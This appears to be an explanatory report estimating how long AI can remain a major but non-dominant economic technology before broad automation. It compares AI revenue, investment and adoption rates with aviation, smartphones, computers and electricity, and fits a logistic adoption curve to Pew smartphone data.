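# How long AI could remain a valuable technology before it automates most of the economy

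## What does it mean for AI to be valuable before it automates the economy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or reading an X-ray. Companies already sell it on a large scale. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how long it will remain a useful and profitable technology in an economy where people do most of the work. Some expect this to last decades, while others expect a few years or less because they think AI systems will soon be able to do most paid work.

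A technology can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year while people still do nearly all the work in the economy. Airlines carry more than four billion passengers a year, and billions of people own a smartphone. Both industries changed how people travel, shop and talk to each other, but nurses and builders still do their jobs, and airlines still employ pilots, mechanics and cabin crew. For AI, the transitional period is the time when it is worth as much as a major industry like these but does only a small part of the economy's work. The period ends with broad automation, when machines do most of the tasks, by economic value, that people now do for pay.

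AI could become one of the largest industries in the world while about 99% of cognitive tasks (those in which people work with information and judgement rather than their hands) remain unautomated. Tom Davidson estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that an economic impact of $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. At the same ratio, $500 billion a year corresponds to about 1%. The conversion is rough because a company's revenue can be smaller than its product's effect on total output, so the 1% is only an order-of-magnitude figure.

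### General-purpose technologies and benchmarks of value

Economists call the technologies with the widest effects general-purpose technologies. *General-Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) sets out three criteria for them and gives the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. The technology should be pervasive, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate as spreading to most sectors. It should have room for technical improvement, so that it gets better and cheaper over time. It should also have "innovational complementarities", which means that it makes other inventions possible or more worthwhile, including new products, processes and ways to organise a business.

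*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the criteria by contrasting the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. Light bulbs raised output per hour as workplaces installed them, but that growth ended once every workplace had them. The dynamo kept improving, and it let factory owners rearrange their machines in ways that belts and shafts had prevented, so the gains came in overlapping waves. Baily, Byrne and colleagues judge that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or computer code, meets all three criteria.

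It is less clear whether airplanes and smartphones meet them. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey offer a narrow definition, which requires many different uses, and a wider one, which they prefer and which requires only wide use across the economy. The airplane has a single generic use, transport, so it qualifies only under the wider definition. Baily and colleagues include the railway, the motor vehicle, the computer and the internet among their examples, but not the airplane or the smartphone. They also point out that productivity growth has been modest during the smartphone era.

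This does not disqualify either product as a benchmark, because economic value and generality are separate properties. The economic historian Alexander Field, whom Bekar and colleagues quote, gives the cotton gin as an example of a single-purpose machine with arguably large effects on productivity. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, which Bekar and colleagues count as a general-purpose technology, yet lasers fitted into the existing structure of the economy without much disruption. Airplanes and smartphones are useful benchmarks because they show how much a technology can earn while people go on doing nearly everything else. Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, broad automation is not necessarily near. Electricity met every criterion for a general-purpose technology more than a century ago, and it did not automate most work.

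### Doing a task and helping a person do it

AI automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, and assists when it helps the person do it faster or better. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI in both roles, as "synthetic labor" that substitutes for cognitive work and as a complement to the skills of workers who know how to use it. A job consists of many tasks, so AI can automate some of them and assist with others. For example, it might draft a secretary's routine letters without supervision but only suggest wording during a difficult phone call.

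AI that assists workers can still reduce employment, and AI that automates a task can leave a job intact if the worker has plenty of other tasks to do. Baily and colleagues cite a field study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which call centre operators became 14% more productive with an AI assistant. The operators still handled the calls, but the same number of calls would take about 12% fewer working hours, so an employer could handle more calls or hire fewer people.

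The important difference for the length of the transitional period is whether AI assists people with a task or does the whole task. As long as AI assists, output still depends on how many people are available and how many hours they work. That limit disappears where AI does the whole task, because a firm can expand by buying more computing power. Measures of AI's reach differ in how they treat this distinction. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, combines estimates of what AI could do with records of what people use it for, and gives automated uses more weight.

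### From invention to everyday use

Several steps separate a new AI system from a change in the economy, and they often take place years apart. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, uses an example from law to summarise how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide these steps. Building a better language model is invention. Turning the model into a legal research tool is application, which they call "innovation". Persuading law firms across the profession to use the tool is adoption, or "diffusion".

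In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the last stage further, because an individual who learns to use a tool changes much less than an organisation that redesigns its procedures or a legislature that amends the law. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits. They also warn against treating access to a tool as use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switch that picks the model automatically. The thinking models had been available all along, so in this case the product's design had held back their use.

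The rest of this report distinguishes between technical capability, adoption and intensity of use. Technical capability is what AI could do if people and firms used it wherever it was worthwhile. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Intensity of use is the share of those users' work or time that involves AI. A firm in which every employee asks a chatbot one question a week has complete adoption but very low intensity of use.

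### Where the period starts and where it ends

Estimating how long AI will be valuable before it automates most of the economy requires defining when that period starts and ends. The start could be when AI reaches a certain level of revenue, such as the year in which AI companies earn as much as airlines, or a certain share of total output or of tasks. There are even more ways to define the end.

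People used to measure the time from "human-level" AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at every intellectual task. Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, thinks "human-level" is a poor starting point because machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people. They could beat every human at chess while they still lacked common sense. If that unevenness persists, AI will have long surpassed people at most tasks by the time it matches them at its worst one, and "human-level" will mark the end of the transition. Baumann proposes instead to measure how long AI systems take to go from contributing 10% of the world economy to 90%. Comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% would also show whether the change is speeding up.

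The measure has difficulties, some of which Baumann raises himself. Only systems that make decisions with some autonomy should count, because otherwise ordinary software would already cover part of the range. When people and machines work together, it can be hard to separate their contributions. AI could also reach a large share of the economy by doing tasks that nobody did before, without displacing anyone.

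A share of tasks also needs a base year. Davidson says that technology may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that come nowhere near automating everything. People moved on to other work. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, therefore weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and it measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. This period ends when the systems are good enough, whether or not anyone has put them to work. A stricter end point would be AI actually doing all of those tasks.

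Others look for a jump in economic growth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth if people use it everywhere it would be profitable. World output now grows by roughly 3.5% a year and doubles in about 20 years; at ten times that rate, it would double in a little over two. Paul Christiano's test, as AI Impacts words it, is whether output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. But growth can be a misleading measure of AI progress. "Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI that can do nearly all work. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the part driven by AI grows for years from a tiny base but barely shows in total output until shortly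 before it dominates.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose all paid work is cognitive, so every measure can use the same list of tasks. The share of tasks that AI is technically able to do grows from 5% in year 0 to 100% in year 7. Firms adopt AI with a lag. Each year, they give it one fifth of the tasks that it could do in the previous year but was not yet doing.

| Year | Tasks AI could do (%) | Tasks AI does (%) |
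|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 35 | 6 |
| 4 | 55 | 12 |
| 5 | 75 | 21 |
| 6 | 90 | 31 |
| 7 | 100 | 43 |
| 8 | 100 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 71 |
| 12 | 100 | 81 |
| 14 | 100 | 88 |
| 15 | 100 | 90 |

The length of the period in this same economy depends on how it is measured. On Davidson's measure, it lasts five years, from year 2 to year 7. On Baumann's, it lasts eleven years, from year 4, the first year in which AI does more than 10% of the work, to year 15. If the period instead starts when AI does 1% of the work, about the size of a major industry, and ends when AI does more than half, it lasts seven years, from year 1 to year 8.

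The three lengths also respond to different events. The second column of results in the table below shows the lengths when uptake is twice as fast, so that firms take up two fifths of the available work each year. The last column uses the original speed, but the final tenth of the tasks is so hard that capability stays at 90% for ten extra years.

| Measure of the period | Original path | Faster uptake | Hard final tasks |
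|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20% to 100% | 5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| AI does 10% to 90% | 11 years | 7 years | 15 years |
| AI does 1% to over half | 7 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The belief that the last tasks will resist automation for a decade is a strong reason to expect a long period on the first two measures, but no reason to expect one on the third. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore give very different numbers.

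All these lengths are in calendar years, but Baumann suggests they could instead be measured in what he calls economic time, which is how long the same economic growth would take at today's pace. A transition in which world output quadrupled would last 40 years in economic time, even if it took only five calendar years.

### Why capability and use need separate measures

In the invented economy, AI could do everything in year 7 but did less than half. Real data also show a gap, but the figures need careful interpretation. Under a common test of capability, a task counts if access to AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) applies this test to the tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A task can pass even if a person still does it, so a high score may mean a lot of assistance and little automation. Some tasks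 pass only with extra software or a reorganised workplace, which someone has to provide first.

Use is much lower than such scores. For computer and mathematical occupations, AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement* reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found 94% in theory but 33% in observed use. Their usage data cover only Claude, so they miss the use of rival products. Surveys of workers avoid that problem. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that nearly a quarter of workers use generative AI in the fifth of the workforce whose occupations suit it best, compared with 1.5% in the fifth whose occupations suit it least. Capability clearly predicts which workers use AI, but not how many, since about three quarters of those in the most suitable occupations do not use it.

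A record that a worker used AI for a task doesn't necessarily show whether the worker handed the task over or only asked for help. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) therefore distinguishes four nested layers: what AI can do, what available tools offer, what workers use, and what they delegate. To study delegation, the paper uses "skill" files, which are written instructions for how an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) should do a recurring piece of work. It compares about 888,000 public files with nearly 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. The pattern of delegation across occupations resembled measures of technical capability more than records of chatbot use, which would make sense if people set up agents only where they work reliably. The exception was the best-paid and most educated occupations, where delegation fell by more than the availability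 of tools could explain. The files come mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters, and the paper's delegation index ranks occupations but doesn't measure the share of work delegated.

The size of today's gap between what AI can do and what it is used for doesn't tell us how long the gap will last. Davidson weakly expects AI capabilities to take about three years to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, provided that the systems do what their makers intend. But he notes that AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and release them late, and that a system far more able than people might help remove the regulatory and other obstacles that had held back earlier ones. Use would then stay low for years before rising very quickly, and anyone watching only adoption figures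 would have little warning of the rise.

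## Is AI already worth as much as airplanes or smartphones?

The transitional period starts once AI is worth as much as a major industry. By sales, AI had not reached that point by early October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest sellers of AI models, together bring in revenue at a rate of about $135 billion a year, which is about 12% of airline revenue and 22% of smartphone sales. Companies now spend more on building data centres than consumers spend on smartphones, but much of that money is a bet on future sales.

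### The size of aviation and of the smartphone industry

IATA, the airlines' trade association, forecasts in *Middle East Disruptions High Fuel Prices Halve Airline Industry Profitability* (2026) that world airline revenue will rise from $1.065 trillion in 2025 to $1.165 trillion in 2026. Jet fuel costs almost 70% more than in 2025, and IATA expects airlines to keep only $23 billion, or 2% of revenue, as net profit.

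Revenue overstates what airlines themselves produce because it includes the value of what they buy from other firms. In 2025, for example, they spent $252 billion on fuel made by oil companies and refineries. Economists therefore prefer value added, which is a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms. Adding up value added across a country's economy gives its total output, or GDP, without counting any product twice.

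Aviation's own value added, including airports and aircraft makers, is a little under 1% of world output. IATA's *Air transport makes a major contribution to global prosperity*, which uses older data, puts the industry's direct contribution at $704 billion, out of a wider total of $2.7 trillion. That total was 3.6% of world output, so the direct part was about 0.9%. The share seems to have changed little since then. In *Supporting economic & social development*, by the aviation industry group ATAG, the direct contribution would rank 20th among countries by GDP. Countries near that rank produce roughly $1 trillion a year.

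Industry groups more often quote a total of $5 trillion. *Value of Aviation* (Matters, 2024) explains that, besides the industry's direct contribution, such totals include its purchases from suppliers (the indirect effect), the spending of wages by people who work for the industry or its suppliers (the induced effect), and spending by tourists who arrive by air. ATAG's *Facts & figures* counts jobs the same way, and only 12.5 million of the 99 million jobs it attributes to aviation are in the industry itself. Some of the other activity would exist without airplanes, since people who could not fly would spend part of their holiday money closer to home. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are less than 3% of the $5 trillion, but that total includes aviation's wider effects on the economy, while the sales figure leaves out AI's.

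The narrowest measure of what smartphones are worth is what people pay for them. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts sales of $613 billion in 2026, up 6.3%, which implies about $577 billion in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global OEM Shipment by Revenue and ASP, Q4 2025* (2026) implies a slightly lower figure for 2025. It reports that the last quarter was the best ever at $142 billion, so the whole year must have come to less than four times that, or $568 billion. Part of the difference may be that Counterpoint calculates average prices at wholesale, as its *Global Smartphone Revenues Q2 2025* notes.

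Smartphone owners also pay for network access and apps. *The Mobile Economy 2026* (GSMA, 2026), a report by the mobile operators' association, estimates that operators, equipment makers and sellers of content and services directly contributed almost $2 trillion in 2025, or about 1.7% of world output. This is too broad a measure of smartphones' value because it includes ordinary phone calls and networks that would exist without them, while handset sales alone are too narrow. GSMA also gives a total of $7.6 trillion, or 6.4% of world output, but nearly two thirds of that is an estimate of how much more productive mobile technology makes the rest of the economy.

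### What AI companies earn

AI companies seldom publish audited annual revenue, so most reports give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The Anthropic figure is for the end of July and comes from a single source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The $135 billion above is the sum of the two, although they are two months apart and Anthropic's has probably risen since.

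A run rate exceeds actual yearly revenue when a company is growing fast. Suppose a company's monthly revenue is $1 billion in January and rises by $500 million each month, reaching $6.5 billion in December. Its run rate at the end of the year is $78 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $45 billion.

OpenAI's figure also calls for caution. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a little over half as much in mid-August as Axios did at the end of September. Revenue may have grown that quickly, or the two reports may have used different definitions or older data.

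The $135 billion leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta, Chinese developers and others. For AI revenue to match smartphone sales, these companies would need to earn about $480 billion a year from AI, around three and a half times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Their actual AI revenue is hard to estimate because they build AI into products that people already paid for or that advertising already funded. If Google shows an AI-written answer above its search results, there is no obvious way to decide how much of that page's advertising revenue to attribute to AI.

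AI is already large compared with a single industry. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that companies producing AI models account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is close to total sales, so it includes what these companies pay their suppliers of computing power. They also find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

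### Chip sales and investment

Adding up the sales of every company in the AI industry makes it look several times larger than it is, because this counts the same money more than once. Suppose an office pays an AI company $100 for a year's subscription. The AI company pays $60 of this to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $40 of that on chips. The three companies report total sales of $200, although the customer spent only $100. Value added avoids this by subtracting what each company pays its suppliers, which leaves $40 for the AI company, $20 for the cloud company and $40 for the chip maker, or $100 in total.

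Chip sales currently far exceed what customers pay for AI. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the three months to late July, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026). That is $356 billion a year at the same rate, more than twice the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies buy chips to use for several years and can fund them with borrowed money or profits from older businesses. Nvidia's sales therefore depend largely on how much AI its customers expect to sell later.

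AI already earns more profit than the airlines. Nvidia alone would earn more than the $45 billion that all the world's airlines made in 2025 if it kept just an eighth of its current revenue, and its actual margin is much higher. But airline profits are unusually easy to exceed, because even in good years airlines earn less on their capital than it costs them.

Investment in AI is larger still. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that projects AI-related capital spending of about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that these four companies alone plan $725 billion in capital spending, 77% more than in 2025, although some will go to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. By comparison, GSMA expects mobile operators to invest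 $1.2 trillion from 2025 to 2030, or about $200 billion a year.

Wang and Chen also cite $285.9 billion of private investment in US AI companies in 2025. Adding this to capital spending can again count the same dollars twice, because an AI company may use its investors' money to rent a data centre that a cloud company has just built.

National accounts include new data centres in output, and $725 billion is about 0.6% of world output. But the accounts value a data centre at what it cost, whether or not it proves useful. Wang and Chen point out that the value of a technology boom depends on whether the investment produces lasting income after wear, energy bills and competition. In the late 1990s, investors were right that the internet would become central to the economy, but many paid far more for internet companies than those companies ever earned.

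| Measure | Aviation | Smartphones | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $1,165 billion (airlines) | $613 billion (handsets) | about $135 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Direct share of world output | about 0.9% | about 1.7% (whole mobile sector) | about 0.1% at most (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Yearly investment | – | about $200 billion (mobile operators) | about $725 billion (four companies) |

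AI leads only in investment. AI's sales are far enough behind that the gap would probably remain even if the other AI developers published comparable figures.

### What users gain beyond the price

Sales can rise while customers become worse off. IDC expects the smartphone market to grow in value in 2026 even though manufacturers will ship 16.7% fewer phones, because the average price will rise by 27.6%. The cause is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres also need. Sales can also greatly understate a product's benefits, especially when it is free, as many chatbots are.

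Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. If a traveller would pay up to $700 for a return flight that costs $462, about the average fare in 2026, the surplus is $238. IATA calculates that the average fare is 26.3% lower than in 2016 after inflation. A lower fare gives the passenger more surplus but the airline less revenue.

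Researchers can estimate what a free online service is worth to its users by asking how much money they would want to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered Facebook users various sums to stay off the site for a month. They carried out the offer for a small random group, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted between about $38 and $48. They also asked hypothetical questions about whole categories of services, and the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year.

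In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson applied this approach to generative AI in the *Wall Street Journal* article *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, and multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million users gives the figure in the title. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 gives a newer estimate of $172 billion a year for the United States, according to Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*. These figures suggest that a typical user values generative AI more than Facebook but far less than search engines. However, the comparison exaggerates AI's position because the AI figure is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the others are medians.

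These estimates are much less certain than sales figures. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and hypothetical questions let them name any sum. The answers also depend on the alternatives. Someone who loses one chatbot can switch to another, so the surplus from a single product may be close to zero even if the surplus from all of them is large. In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Stanford economist Phil Trammell describes a similar problem with revenue. If Amazon's customers would otherwise have shopped at Walmart and been almost as satisfied, Amazon could earn billions while making consumers only slightly better off. He sees a related risk in the market for language models, where customers quickly move to whichever company has the best model.

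Trammell also doubts that a single number can compare old and new products. He imagines an economy whose only good is horses. More horses make people better off, but no number of them would give someone what a middle-class American has today. Anson Ho, who interviews him, would not give up his laptop for any number of loaves of bread. If many people felt that way about smartphones or AI, the consumer surplus from those products would have no meaningful dollar value. Consumer surplus is good evidence that AI is worth more than its sales, but it cannot show whether AI is worth as much as smartphones yet.

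### Dating the start of the period

Measured by sales, the transitional period has not begun. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled every year from its present level, it would pass today's smartphone sales around the end of 2028 and today's airline revenue around the end of 2029. If it grew by 30% a year, it would pass smartphone sales in about 2032 and airline revenue in about 2035. Counting other AI companies' sales would make all these dates earlier. Davidson's ratio suggests a slightly lower threshold of $500 billion a year, at which AI would do about 1% of cognitive tasks. The two companies would reach that threshold during 2028 if their revenue doubled every year.

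The period began in 2026 if measured by investment, because planned spending by the four largest investors rose above smartphone sales that year. AI sales are the better measure here, because investment could collapse before AI became about as useful as airplanes or smartphones.

The choice makes little difference if broad automation arrives in 2060, since the period would last either 34 years or about 31. If broad automation arrives at the end of 2030, the period would last either more than four years or, even if AI revenue doubles every year until then, about two.

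## How fast did smartphones and earlier technologies spread, and how does AI compare?

Sales are a poor guide to how many people use AI, because many users pay nothing. In the United States, about 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs by spring 2026. That share has been growing by about seven percentage points a year, close to the pace of smartphone ownership in the early 2010s and about three times that of workplace computers in the 1980s. But AI assists with only about 6% of all working hours. The comparison with smartphones therefore helps predict when most people will use AI, but is little help in predicting when AI will do most of the work.

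### The adoption curve

A new product usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to take it up. On a chart, the share of users over time looks like a stretched letter S. The most common formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of people who use the product at time t. K is the ceiling, which the share approaches but never reaches. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K, which is also when it grows fastest. The number r sets how fast adoption spreads, and e is about 2.718. While there are still few users, an r of 0.3 means their number grows by about 35% a year.

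The formula assumes that people take up a product after seeing others use it. New users then arrive faster when there are more existing users to see, but more slowly when there are fewer non-users left, so the share s grows at the rate r × s × (1 − s/K).

The time s takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K, depends only on r. The term e^(−r(t − t0)) equals 9 when s is 10% of K, which is ln 9 / r years before the midpoint, and 1/9 when s is 90% of K, which is ln 9 / r years after it. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, the rise takes about 4.4/r years, or about ten years if r is 0.44.

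### Fitting the curve to smartphones

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has measured smartphone ownership since 2011. The share of adults who own one has stood at 91% since 2024, so 91% is a reasonable value for K. The formula can also be written as

ln(s / (K − s)) = r(t − t0)

which means that the left-hand side should rise by r every year. In May 2011, 35% of adults owned a smartphone, and ln(35/56) is −0.47. In February 2019, 81% did, and ln(81/10) is 2.09. The difference is 2.56 over 7.7 years, which gives an r of about 0.33. The left-hand side passes zero in autumn 2012, so that is the midpoint. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/0.33, or about 13 years.

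| Date | Adults with a smartphone, Pew (%) | Fitted curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35 | 35 |
| November 2012 | 46 | 46 |
| December 2014 | 59 | 61 |
| November 2016 | 77 | 72 |
| January 2018 | 77 | 77 |
| February 2021 | 85 | 86 |
| June 2026 | 91 | 90 |

The curve comes within about six percentage points of every Pew survey, although it is based on only two of them and the ceiling. Some of the gap is survey noise, since Pew's three results from January 2014 range from 55% to 58%. Pew also changed its method, using telephone interviews until 2021, web and postal questionnaires in 2023, and all three from 2024.

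The fit is less reliable before 2011. The curve puts smartphone ownership at 9% of adults in spring 2006, more than a year before Apple released the iPhone. Early adoption probably happened later and faster than the curve shows, which would mean the full rise took less than 13 years.

### How long earlier technologies took

In *Innovation At The Speed Of AI*, US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller (2025) gives a rough history in which half of American homes had electricity by 1920 and 85% by 1945. The 1920 date may be slightly early, since *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses official historical statistics in which electric service reached about 40% of homes only around 1922. By either account, electricity took several decades to reach half of homes after the first power stations opened in the early 1880s.

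Computers spread through workplaces over about twenty years. The US Census Bureau asked employed adults whether they used one at work, and Esposito and Zhang report that 25% did in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. The internet spread faster, from 16% of workers in 1997 to 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, although the 16-point jump in the last year may partly reflect changes in the survey.

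Air travel spread much more slowly. The first scheduled passenger airline began flying in 1914, but surveys published by Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade association, suggest that only about half of American adults had ever flown by 1971. The share reached about four fifths in the late 1990s. Even these figures overstate how quickly air travel spread, because they include people who had flown only once, as children.

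| Technology in the United States | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | homes connected | about 50% (early 1920s) | 85% (1945) |
| Air travel | adults who have ever flown | about 50% (1971) | about 80% (late 1990s) |
| Computers | workers using one at work | 25% (1984) | 56% (2003) |
| Internet | workers using it at work | 16% (1997) | 42% (2001) |
| Smartphones | adults owning one | 35% (2011) | 91% (2024) |

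Popular accounts often exaggerate how fast recent technologies spread. Pew's surveys found that smartphone ownership was between 51% and 58% in 2013, six years after the iPhone's release, but Waller says that smartphones took only six years to become universal.

All these figures are for one rich country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though the lag varied widely between countries and was much shorter for newer technologies. They also estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the gap in income per person between countries.

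AI products reach new countries almost immediately, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot where the company offers it, but usage is still very uneven. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divided each country's share of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These figures cover only Claude, so they may be misleading for countries where a rival chatbot is more popular.

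### Why smartphones spread so quickly

Smartphones needed little new infrastructure. Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage* reported that 83% of American adults already had some kind of mobile phone when Pew first measured smartphone ownership. They already had a network, a contract and a shop that sold handsets, so they could switch to a smartphone the next time they replaced their phone. Electricity required a company to run a wire to each home, and Appel and colleagues note that farms waited more than 30 years longer than cities.

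Buying a smartphone was also a personal decision that did not require an employer to approve it or rearrange anything. Factory owners had to change much more to switch to electric motors, and eight years after the Niagara transmission line of 1896, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power.

Chatbots have all the advantages of smartphones and a few more. Appel and colleagues attribute AI's rapid uptake to its usefulness, its ability to run on existing devices and networks, and the ease of using it by typing or speaking. Many chatbots are also free. We should therefore expect individuals to adopt AI at least as fast as they adopted smartphones. But we can't infer much from this about uses that require a company to reorganise its records, procedures or staff.

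### How many people and firms use AI

The most useful survey for comparing AI with earlier technologies is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI to it in August 2024. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they copied the wording and order of the government's earlier questions about computers and the internet and replaced the name of the technology. The question about work is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", so someone who uses it once a month can answer yes.

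*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which collects about 5,000 responses per wave from a commercial panel whose members answer questionnaires for small payments. These people may be more comfortable with computers than the average American. The researchers weight the answers to match the population by age, education, income and other characteristics. The results also agree with government surveys on measures the researchers did not use to select the sample, such as earnings and hours. Their figure for ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that recruited people by postal address and included households without internet access.

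The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 37.4% a year later and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The share of adults who use it for any purpose rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026.

The latest wave, from August 2026, shows little further growth. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts use of any kind at 60.8%, within sampling error of the May figure. It puts use at work at 40.5%, which may not be comparable with the earlier 45.2%. The new figure is closer to the survey's narrower measure of people who used AI for work in the past week, which was 39.2% in the second quarter. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that workers are giving AI up.

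The estimates are also less precise than their decimal places imply, although the direction of the trend is much clearer than its exact level. Deming put overall use at 39.4% in a 2024 interview, but Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* now gives 44.6% for the same survey wave. That five-point revision is large compared with the sampling error, which is only about 1.4 points either way in a survey of 5,000 people.

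Other surveys give similar results, allowing for differences in their questions. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 puts adoption of generative AI at 53% of the population within three years, which is between the Real-Time Population Survey's figures for late 2024 and May 2026. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, 50% used AI at work, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* That includes people who use AI only a few times a year. The same measure was 21% in 2023, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. Only 28% of employees used AI at least a few times a week in February 2026, and 13% used it every day.

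The share of firms that use AI is smaller than the share of workers who do. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's business survey asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7% did in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025. The survey then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share immediately rose to 17% or 18%. Most of that jump came from the new question, since few firms could have started using AI within a month. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share on the new question rose to 22% by July 2026, and Esposito and Zhang report 24% for October.

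Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the old measure, weighted by employment, had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11%, which suggested that firms were losing interest. The growth since then on the new question shows that the fall was not the start of a lasting decline.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the surveys for late 2025 and finds that about 18% of firms but 41% of workers were using AI. Both figures can be right. Suppose an economy has one company with 55 employees and nine with five each. If everyone at the large company uses AI and no one else does, 10% of firms but 55% of workers are users. Workers may also use chatbots on their own phones without their employers counting it.

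### When to start the clock

Claims such as "AI spread three times as fast as the computer" depend on the start date chosen for each technology. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) count from the first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. They found that AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster than both the computer and the internet when use at work and at home was combined. Workplace use has grown a great deal since then, and according to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took.

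Esposito and Zhang start earlier, at what they call the first usable product: the first ready-made personal computers of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995, and GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. These starting dates make AI more than three years older and computers four years older.

| | Computers at work | Internet at work | Generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 46% in 1993 | 42% in 2001 | 45% in spring 2026 |
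| Years since first usable product | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Years since first mass-market product | 12 | 6 | 3.5 |

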